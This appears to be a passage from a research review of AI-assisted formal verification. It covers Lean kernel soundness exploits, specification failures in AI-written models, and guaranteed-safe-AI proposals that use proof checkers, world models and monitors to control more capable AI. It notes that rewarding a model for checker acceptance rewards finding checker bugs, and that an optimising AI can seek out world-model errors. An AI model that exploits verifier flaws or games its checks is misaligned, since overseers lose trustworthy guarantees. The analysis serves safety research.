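Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's mathematical library. Little software has a specification that short or that widely accepted.

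### Labour, size and strength

| Project | What the proof covers | Lines of proof | Time or labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | The kernel's C code meets its full specification | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | 239 compiled test programs end normally | About 180 million | A few weeks |
| AlphaProof Code, 2026 | Selected security properties of one compiled Signal test program | More than 3 million | Five people for four weeks |

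The saving in labour is very large even on cautious assumptions. Anthropic names 15 authors. If they had all worked full time for four weeks, they would have spent 60 person-weeks, or a little over one person-year, on 239 programs. The Signal proof took 20 person-weeks.

An exact ratio to seL4's 20 person-years would be misleading, because the seL4 team proved a far stronger property. A kernel has to keep its data consistent over an unlimited number of calls, while a fuzz harness handles one input and exits. The seL4 team also had to write the specification and build many of its tools, whereas the 2026 projects could use mature proof assistants, and Theorem already had a formal description of RISC-V. The new proofs are stronger in one respect, because they cover the compiled code, while the 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. The newer projects also replaced labour with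 computing. Lim and colleagues say that the token cost still has to fall, as does the need to re-prove code that several libraries share.

Maintaining proofs should take less work too. When a library changes, software can generate the new theorem and an agent can look for a new proof. The seL4 team had to repair its proof largely by hand.

But attackers benefit from the same models. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic's own scans produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. A proof has an advantage here because a machine can check it, and once it rules out a kind of bug, nobody needs to keep looking for bugs of that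 kind.

The number of verified programs has grown more than their size. Researchers can now verify hundreds of programs at once, but a typical one has 18,000 instructions, and the verification of larger systems such as CPython is still mostly unfinished. The strength of the properties proved has improved least. Stronger results depend on a published standard, as for zlib, or on experts who decide what to prove, as for Signal. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion from academic research.

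Kleppmann's prediction has so far been more accurate about the cost of proofs than about their use. Software companies are beginning to experiment with proofs. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), made with Microsoft Research, is a prototype in which a team agrees on what a program should do. Instead of reading the agent's code line by line, the team then relies on a proof, and on tests where no proof is possible.

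None of these projects verified a trained neural network. Neural network verifiers already ran without human help once someone had stated the property to check, so cheaper labour does little about the main obstacles to verifying networks, which are computing time and missing specifications.

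## What must still be trusted when a proof has been checked?

AI agents now write proofs that nobody reads. This is safe only if the specification, the model, the assumptions and the checker are all correct. Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about this decades before AI could write proofs, and their arguments apply to AI-written proofs too.

### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Mathematicians almost never write out a complete formal deduction. They explain the proof to colleagues, circulate drafts and send it to referees, and if it survives, others restate it, generalise it and use it. Errors come to light because people examine the proof, as when Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem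 after it had stood for eleven years.

De Millo and colleagues argued that program verifications can never go through this process because they are long, shallow and dull, and nobody would choose to read them. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to accept this on blind faith, and might then remove safeguards that the program still needed. They also expected that no real program would ever pass. They added that real specifications change constantly and can be as long as the programs themselves. The French railways' payroll, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates.

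In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), published in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, Leslie Lamport replied to De Millo and colleagues that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, whatever the majority thinks. Lamport compared programmers who only test with geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on some diagrams. In a later note on the letter, Lamport complained that De Millo and colleagues had contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive advocates held. John McCarthy pointed out in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that researchers had always expected the proofs to be too long and dull for people, which is why they wanted computers to check them.

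The defenders of verification were right that a machine could check long proofs. Anthropic and Theorem's 391-line parser has about 24 times as many lines of proof per line of code as De Millo and colleagues imagined, and the checker accepted the proof without anyone having to read it. De Millo and Lipton still stood by their paper in a 2021 discussion, according to Computational Complexity's *I went to the “debate” about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021).

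One part of the paper that holds up is the observation by De Millo and colleagues that a requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so some step between them must be informal. Two of the letter writers developed this point. Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, found that errors in specifications cost far more to fix than ordinary bugs, and that a proof cannot detect them because the program meets its specification. Joshua Turner noted that a formal specification is much like a program and prone to the same mistakes. Checking proofs by machine does not solve either problem.

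### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Officials judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith asked whether a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented the false alarm.

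Smith argued that a proof cannot establish that a computer will act correctly in the world. A computer acts on a model, which must leave things out to be usable, but its actions take place in the real world, which includes everything the model omits. Engineers write both the program and the specification in terms of the model, so a proof that the two agree cannot reveal that the model omits something important. Smith therefore wanted to call what such proofs establish "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

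Specifications can also fail on purely mathematical problems. In one of Smith's examples, a program must factor a number C by finding A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it answers 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14. Smith still thought proofs were useful, because attempting one forces people to spell out their model, which exposes many simple bugs.

McCarthy wrote two specifications for a program that directs aircraft to land. The first relates the messages the program receives to the instructions it sends, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The second is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots following instructions. Proving that the second is met requires a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, which makes the proof ordinary applied mathematics.

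### Can anyone verify a physical machine?

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform is impossible even in theory. Barwise sets out his argument in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Verification is supposed to guarantee mathematically how a program will perform. Deduction gives certainty about abstract objects such as algorithms, but these cannot run. A program runs on a physical computer, and people know how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. So deduction cannot guarantee how the program will perform.

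Bevier, Smith and Young, who defended verification, answered that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who rejected such models would have to reject physics too. Barwise held that the theorem is about a model of the computer and is true of the real computer to the extent that the model fits. He thought models of computers were unusually good, and models of users and surroundings much worse.

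Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, counters the claim that verification is impossible with a specification that is always true. Every physical machine meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim, but only with a specification that places no requirements on the machine.

Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Some people came close to that view, including McCarthy, who described the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test a program on individual cases. The seL4 developers still test their kernel. Paulson lists tests of its speed, its unverified configurations, and whether its interface is the one they intended.

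The two sides ended up closer than the tone of the dispute suggested. In an online post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), Fetzer accepted proofs as one method among several for assessing software. Fetzer still denied that proofs are conclusive, that they should be the main method, and that verification always requires one. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with Fetzer, agreed with nearly all of this. Ralph Johnson objected that testing isn't conclusive either.

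### Empty theorems and invented models

McCarthy listed what can still be wrong after a computer has checked a proof. The machine may break down or differ from its manual, the compiler or the checker may have a bug, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. Recent cases, many involving AI, show how such failures happen.

Tolmach and Klaus describe a specification failure from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. One model, Kimina, was given the false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an implication with an impossible premise is true whatever its conclusion, so the false step became a provable but vacuous theorem. All the specially trained models in the test made silent changes of this kind, and the models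 that were best at translating correct statements made the most. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

Even experts can write a wrong model of a system. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, for example, omitted the limit on the size of certain numbers. AI-written models can match the real system even less closely. Researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several servers, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. An AI model's description of a similar system, ZooKeeper, kept outdated votes that the real program overwrites. Descriptions by leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax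 but about 46% for agreement with the code.

A proof can depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down, and those assumptions can fail. Fuzz tests of lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean, found two bugs that did not contradict anything the developers had proved (kirancodes, 2026). In the first, a crafted 156-byte ZIP file gave the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Lean's runtime system overflowed when it calculated how much memory to reserve, so it reserved only 23 bytes. The proofs assumed that the runtime system was correct, but every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug. The second bug let an attacker disable lean-zip's archive parser, because the parser used the stated size without checking it, and no specification covered this behavior.

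### False theorems that Lean accepted

A bug in the checker can be worse than a bad specification. Someone who gets the checker to accept one contradiction can prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean had several such bugs in the summer of 2026, and AI helped find some of them.

Lean's release notes of 22 July (Lean 2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

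Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which had no declared gaps. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the disproof was invalid because it exploited an error in how the kernel handled a complicated kind of data type. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

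This bug did get past comparator. According to the release notes for the corrected version of Lean (2026), the independent checker nanoda did not have this bug but had another. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that Lean could display its marks of approval in the editor next to a nonsensical proof. The security company found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The flaw was in a function that extracts parts of a text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Someone who relies on these marks is therefore trusting more than the kernel.

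McCarthy thought a faulty verifier was unlikely to have exactly the error that would make it certify itself. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but if developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, they also reward it for finding the checker's mistakes. Bugs that an honest mathematician would never run into may then matter.

### What the VEIL team found in its definitions

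Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a different problem, at the cryptography company Succinct. Succinct's program VEIL adds privacy to cryptographic proof systems, so that someone can show that a computation was correct without revealing anything about the secret data in it, a property known as zero-knowledge. VEIL relied on about 30 pages of new mathematics that no outside expert had reviewed, so the team asked Claude to formalise the main theorems in Lean.

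The work exposed an error in the paper. The team had claimed that one protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that an observer who follows the rules learns nothing. The protocol is only statistically zero-knowledge, which allows a negligible leak. Dalal says this makes no difference to practical implementations.

Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, and the team never caught it cheating. It had more trouble with the definitions and theorem statements. It could not find a suitable way to define an interactive protocol, so people designed the definition by hand. It also repeatedly put "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. "For every number there is a larger one" is true, while "there is a number larger than every number" is false, yet the two look almost the same in symbols. In a zero-knowledge claim, this swap can turn the intended theorem into a different one.

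The other serious mistake was in how Claude's definition described attackers. In a protocol with several rounds, a dishonest participant can use everything seen so far. The definition left out some of this information, so the theorem would have covered only attackers who forget part of what they have seen. The protocol could therefore be insecure against a real attacker even if the proof were correct.

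People spent one to two times as long on the formalisation as on writing the paper, whereas the usual factor is about ten. They spent most of that time reviewing statements and definitions over dozens of rounds. Dalal now recommends writing the definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

### More verified software than anyone can examine

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proofs need no human review, but the definitions, the model of the system and the prover do. Keles contrasts this with testing, where a bug report identifies a particular failure that a person can examine. A theorem covers every case, so a mistake in any one definition can ruin it.

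Readers could once usually assume that researchers had not spent years proving something trivial, since their reputations depended on it. Reviewers also examined projects such as seL4 and CompCert, other researchers built on them, and bugs still turned up. Keles suggests that if AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten, it has perhaps multiplied "formally verified software" by a thousand. These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A proof that takes an afternoon is not evidence that anyone thought hard about the specification, and the number of people who can judge specifications has not grown a thousandfold. Definitions still need the community of readers that De Millo and colleagues mistakenly thought proofs needed.

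Reviewers have less to read than the number of verified programs suggests. Anthropic and Theorem's 239 theorems all have the same form and use the same model of the processor, so reviewers can examine both once and then read a short test harness for each program. Reviewers have more to read when every project uses its own definitions, as VEIL did.

Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they proved and what they trusted. This would make a trivial specification easier to spot, though it wouldn't improve any specification. Keles also expects less from verification the closer software gets to its users, because a comfortable screen layout can't be formally defined the way a database's interface can.

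### Which remedies shrink the trusted base

Proofs about compiled binaries remove the compiler and the definition of the programming language from the trusted base, but people must then trust a model of the processor and of how the operating system runs programs. Keles expects the processor model to be simpler, and the same one works for every programming language, so the trusted base shrinks. However, the specification is no better than before. A sorting function that always returns the empty list still satisfies a weak specification after compilation.

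Independent checkers also reduce what people have to trust, because a false theorem must get past all of them. They work well against accidental bugs. Kumar's double exploit shows that they are weaker against a deliberate search for flaws, though each additional checker makes such a search harder. According to later Lean release notes, some kernel bugs get past comparator unless people also use an external checker such as nanoda. But every checker examines the same statement, so even ten of them would accept the vacuous theorem about 3ˣ = 5.

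Tolmach and Klaus recommend replacing AI-written models of a program with mechanical translation, in which fixed rules convert the source code into the language of the proof assistant. We must then trust one translator instead of many separate models. This is worthwhile because engineers can correct a faulty rule once for all programs, and can also prove the translator correct, as Leroy did for most of the CompCert compiler.

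When a model can run as a program, engineers can also compare it with the original on large numbers of generated inputs. Specifications need tests too, and the most useful ones check whether a specification rejects wrong answers. A tester who tried 1 and 14 as a deliberately bad factorisation would find that Smith's specification accepts it. For a theorem with premises, the tester can look for an example that satisfies them, which would have exposed the flaw in Kimina's translation. Passing such tests doesn't prove a specification right, so it remains in the trusted base, but people have a better reason to trust it.

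AI can help people read specifications, but it is not yet a good substitute for human readers. In a study of Verus specifications that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. A team that accepts a specification because an AI judge approved it is trusting the judge instead of the specification. At Succinct, Claude built a document that showed each theorem in English next to its Lean version, and people compared the two. Dalal reports that the team found most of the problems only after it had this document.

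Formal methods work best when people already know what they want the program to do. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) argues that for most software, what the program should do depends on how it interacts with the outside world, and that a better programming language can do little to settle that.

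## Can safety in the physical world be specified and proved?

Much of the harm people fear from AI would happen outside the computer. To prove anything about that harm, engineers need a model of the program and also a world model, which describes the part of the world where the harm would happen. DNA synthesis is a good test of how far this approach can go. A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from a sequence of letters in a computer file. Laboratories use it to develop medicines, but somebody could also use it to make a dangerous virus, and biosecurity experts worry that AI will help design one.

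### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier checks whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The British research agency ARIA set up a programme to pursue the idea.

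In this design, the AI proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the verifier approves it. The verifier therefore doesn't have to analyse the AI's neural network. If a model with a trillion parameters proposes a DNA sequence, the verifier only has to check the sequence. This avoids the size limit on neural-network verification, but safety then depends almost entirely on the world model and the specification.

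Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
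| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised content |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
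| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Such sampling, guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

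They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people can rely on the checker instead of reading the proof. Engineers can mix levels, for example by modelling a machine's sensors strictly and the people around it more loosely.

A trained simulator is only at level 1, however good its predictions are. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to act on. A simulator that is right 99.9% of the time may still be wrong in the rare situations where people get hurt.

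### Proof as a restraint on cleverer systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) claims that proof is the only guaranteed way to control an AI more intelligent than people. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something impossible, and checking a proof takes little computation. One checker the paper mentions has 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and a proof that it meets its specification, and people would need to trust only the specification and the checker.

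They expect the deployed systems to be mostly ordinary verified software. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into code with proofs. Special hardware would run only programs that come with a valid proof, and would erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering.

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that no method other than proof is enough. Under the theorem, a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that satisfies them. They reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and that a powerful enough AI may find that way.

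For a computer considered alone, this is right, but the theorem doesn't say that anyone can find the proof. The shortest proof might amount to listing every state of the machine. In the physical world, a proof may also be missing because we don't know enough. Suppose the axioms for a building don't mention whether its locks can be picked. The axioms then allow for a lock that can be picked, so nobody can use them to prove the building secure, even if the real locks can't be picked. Conversely, a building proved secure from false axioms can still have a real weakness. An AI could also attack the proof checker, and the bugs found in Lean's kernel in 2026 show that this is a realistic worry.

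The argument is more convincing as a case against relying on tests alone. Tests cover the situations that testers think of, and an intelligent attacker looks for others. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, recommend a milder approach, a portfolio of methods in which testing is a weaker layer that takes fewer resources.

### Two claims about a DNA synthesiser

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They propose a world in which "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety". Whether anyone could build such a machine depends on what "safety" means.

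It could mean that an authority has approved the sequence. Suppose a biosafety board puts a digital signature on every sequence it considers safe. The specification is then

for every sequence x, if the machine builds x, then x carries a valid signature from the board.

This formula describes a program that reads a file, checks a signature and starts the machine, and it contains no biology. AI agents now verify programs of that kind. The proof would assume that nobody can forge a signature, that the hardware behaves as modelled, and that nobody has rewired the machine to bypass the controller. If the board signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will build it even though the theorem holds.

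A list of forbidden sequences would be less restrictive, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention as a near-term goal synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. But such a list can't include a virus that nobody has described yet. A list of approved sequences excludes new viruses, though it also delays new research until the board has examined it.

The buyer must also know that the chips in the laboratory machine match the design in the proof. Few people can check this, although anyone can check the proof itself on a laptop. Sceptics conclude that such guarantees would need continual physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on hardware that detects tampering, and they list formal models of tamper detection among the unsolved problems. Researchers could test this part of the dispute by giving the machine to hired attackers, as DARPA did with its drone and helicopter.

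"Safety" could instead mean that nothing the machine builds will harm people. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. The model would have to cover which proteins the sequence encodes, what they do in different bodies, how a resulting virus spreads, and what people might do with it.

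Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that nobody yet knows what all the DNA in the human body does. The thousand years are a figure of speech, and AI may speed up biology a great deal. But the objection is a fair response to Tegmark and Omohundro, because the same passage of their paper calls for AI that makes only designs "provably safe for humans". Elsewhere they argue that work on provable safety need not wait for a formal definition of "Don't harm humans", because properties that are easy to specify, such as those in computer security, are already worth proving. The board's signature is one such property.

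### When the model is slightly wrong

Suppose somebody does build a model of how DNA causes disease, and proves that an approved sequence causes harm with probability at most ε in the model. What this says about real people depends on how far the model is from reality. One measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two descriptions give to the same event. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart. If the model is within a distance δ of reality, the two probabilities of harm differ by at most δ, so

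real probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

When ε is well below δ, strengthening the proof barely lowers the bound. For example, with ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻³, the bound is 0.001001, and reducing ε to zero would lower it only to 0.001. Making the model ten times as accurate would lower it to about 0.0001.

Errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation themselves. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, then a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

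(1 − δ)ⁿ.

For δ = 10⁻³ and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%, even though the proof rules out every failure in the model. To reach 99.9%, δ would have to be about 10⁻⁶. One suggested remedy is to approve the system for a short period and verify it again before it continues, which keeps n small for each approval. The risks of successive periods still add up unless each new check also corrects the model.

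A proof cannot supply the value of δ, because it cannot reveal what its model leaves out. Brian Cantwell Smith argued this in 1985, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues it again. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also accepts that the gap between simulation and reality never closes completely. Engineers can estimate δ by comparing predictions with observations, but showing that it is small takes a lot of data. By the same arithmetic as for the sorting function, they would need three million trials without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than one in a million, and nobody can run such trials of new viruses on people.

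An AI that searches for the best approved action makes the problem worse, because it may select actions the model is wrong about. Suppose it considers a million designs, and the model wrongly passes one in a thousand. Then 1,000 dangerous designs are approved. If these also score highest on the AI's task, it will choose one of them every time. The value of δ must therefore hold for the actions the AI selects, not for typical ones. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes a related criticism of Dalrymple and colleagues: when the model is the wrong kind of model, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic.

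Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it. Developers who have a proof must still convince everyone that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time directly on the question of which threats matter and why. The sum ε + δ supports this objection, since the proof reduces ε but not δ.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Virologists can criticise a written model of infection more easily than an assumption hidden in training data. That is an advantage, but it lowers δ only if the critics find the errors. Researchers could test whether they do by planting flaws in a system and giving one group of reviewers a formal world model and another an ordinary threat analysis. If the first group found no more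 flaws than the second, the extra work of building a formal model would be hard to justify.

### Incomplete rules

Sceptics also doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. A proof deduces its conclusion from rules, and biology has no complete set of rules for what a new virus will do to a person. Predicting this exactly might require simulating the virus and a whole body for years. In 2022, a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with an unusually small genome. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and they are far more complicated than that bacterium.

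Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories of physics are completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This may be true, but it doesn't help much with viruses, because nobody can calculate the course of a disease from particle physics. Biologists instead use higher-level models that they fit to data.

A safety proof doesn't need an exact prediction. Total variation distance counts errors about every event, but safety only requires that the model never understate the harm. Supporters therefore aim for a sound overapproximation, a model whose possible outcomes include everything that can really happen.

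A car approaching a pedestrian shows how this works. Suppose the car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, and the model assumes only that the pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. At 36 km/h the car needs two seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian can cover six metres. So if the car keeps that speed only while everyone is more than six metres from its path, it can always stop before anyone reaches the path.

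The same car would have to slow to 12 km/h to pass someone standing two metres from its path. If the model allowed for people who run at 6 metres per second, the limit would be 6 km/h. A more cautious model covers more of what people do, but it permits less driving. The dispute is therefore partly about whether models can be cautious enough to be sound and still let the AI do something useful.

For viruses, a cautious model could cover only the first step of infection, in which the virus enters a cell, usually by attaching one of its proteins to a protein on the cell's surface. If none of the proteins that a sequence encodes could let a virus into any human cell, the virus could not infect anyone, so the model would not need to simulate the rest of the body. But it would reject some useful products, such as gene therapies that have to enter cells, and it would not cover toxins or crop diseases.

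Researchers could test this proposal by trying such a model on known viruses that they had not used to build it. A single virus that infects people but passes the check would show that the model is unsound. The share of harmless sequences that it rejects would show whether it is useful. Even if the model passed many such tests, it might still fail on viruses unlike any known one.

Society is harder to model cautiously than traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities and having the verifier check them all. Running speed limits what a pedestrian can do. But a reader can ignore a chatbot's answer, put it in a speech or use it in a fraud, and a cautious model has to allow for the worst use of every sentence. The verifier would then reject almost everything the chatbot could say. Some supporters of the method accept that it is a poor fit for chatbots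 and propose applying it to systems such as electrical grids and supply chains instead.

### Missing measurements

Even complete rules would not be enough without data about the starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Current methods are far from able to collect all such facts. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, that took up 1.4 petabytes.

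Supporters reply that a bound can hold for a whole range of starting states. A weight on a spring is a simple example. If there is no friction or outside force, its total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. Suppose k is 100 newtons per metre and all that anyone knows about the start is that E is at most 2 joules. The weight can then never be more than 20 centimetres from its resting point, however long it swings. The proof requires no simulation and no exact measurement of where the weight started.

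Constant energy is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof. The equivalent for infection might be a strength of attachment below which a virus cannot enter anyone's cells. Experiments would have to establish whether such a threshold exists and how much it varies between people. If biologists find no threshold, the missing measurements will matter as much as the sceptics say.

### Hard proofs and few precedents

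Another objection is that proofs about physical systems would be extremely hard, and that an AI capable of finding them might already be dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro expected in 2023 that AI might soon prove properties of programs far faster and better than people. They were largely right about this, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show.

But the sceptics worried less about finding proofs than about writing models and specifications, and the evidence that AI can do this is weaker. No proof checker can detect that a model of a virus is wrong. AI-written models often fail to match even existing software, which is much easier to inspect than a virus. A fair test for biology would be whether AI-written models correctly predict the results of experiments that nobody has done yet.

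Sceptics also point out that no car, drone or DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot hurt anyone. Such proofs would be so valuable that somebody would probably be selling them if they were practical. NASA's engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself.

Supporters can point to some precedents. In 2015, researchers proved under what conditions the advice of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, keeps two aircraft apart. The proof assumed that the aircraft respond to the advice as modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

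The history of bridges is good evidence that models can prevent a lot of harm. However, the 0.4% was observed, not proved, and the engineers who designed those bridges wanted them to stand. An AI searching for a bridge that obeys every rule and still falls down would test the rules much harder. People would learn more from a trial in which outsiders tried to break a physical system with a published bound on its failure rate than from further argument about precedents.

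### Watching for errors after deployment

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI while it operates and switching to a trustworthy backup system if the world model's predictions turn out wrong. Some sceptics like the idea but ask why a system with a guarantee would need it. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", since the monitor is there because δ is not zero. But engineers also combine calculations with alarms in ordinary systems, so it is no reason to reject the design.

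*When World Models Lie* (2026) develops this idea for systems that plan with a learned world model. The method estimates the model's prediction errors from observations during operation and uses them to correct its estimate of how safe each state is, which is meant to make the system act more conservatively where its model has been wrong. A classifier trained on examples determines which states count as failures, so the method still depends on that classifier being right.

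A monitor helps only if it can detect the error before the harm occurs. A car that detects an error in its model can stop within seconds. With a DNA synthesiser, the first sign that the model was wrong about a virus might be people falling ill, and by then it would be too late to switch off the machine.

### A cautious committee

All these difficulties come from relying on one world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping many models, called theories, and using the highest estimate of harm from any plausible one. The paper compares this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote could go against the correct member, but a committee that always adopts its members' highest estimate of harm will never underestimate the danger.

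In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so each starts with a prior weight, its probability before any data. Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the probability the theory gave to the observations, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior weights. The system ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

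For example, suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and predict that building a certain DNA sequence will cause harm with probability 0.1%, 0.2% and 30%, respectively. With α = 0.1, the system drops the third theory because its weight is less than a tenth of the three theories' total weight of 1, so the highest remaining estimate is 0.2%. With α = 0.04, it keeps the third theory, and the highest estimate is 30%. A weighted average of all three would be about 1.6%. If the limit were 1%, the system would build the sequence with α = 0.1, but refuse with α = 0.04 or if it used the weighted average.

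The main theorem says when this caution is enough. Let p be the prior weight of the true theory, and q the chance of failure that people will accept. If α is less than q × p, then

with probability at least 1 − q, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept.

The proof tracks 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory, which never rises on average because the true theory generates the data. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that offers no expected profit. The probability that such a price ever rises to 1/q times its starting value is at most q, since otherwise people could make money by buying the share and waiting. So with probability at least 1 − q, the weight of the true theory never falls below q × p, which is more than α, and the system never drops the true theory. The theorem covers every moment and every action at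 once, and it doesn't require the data to come from a fixed source.

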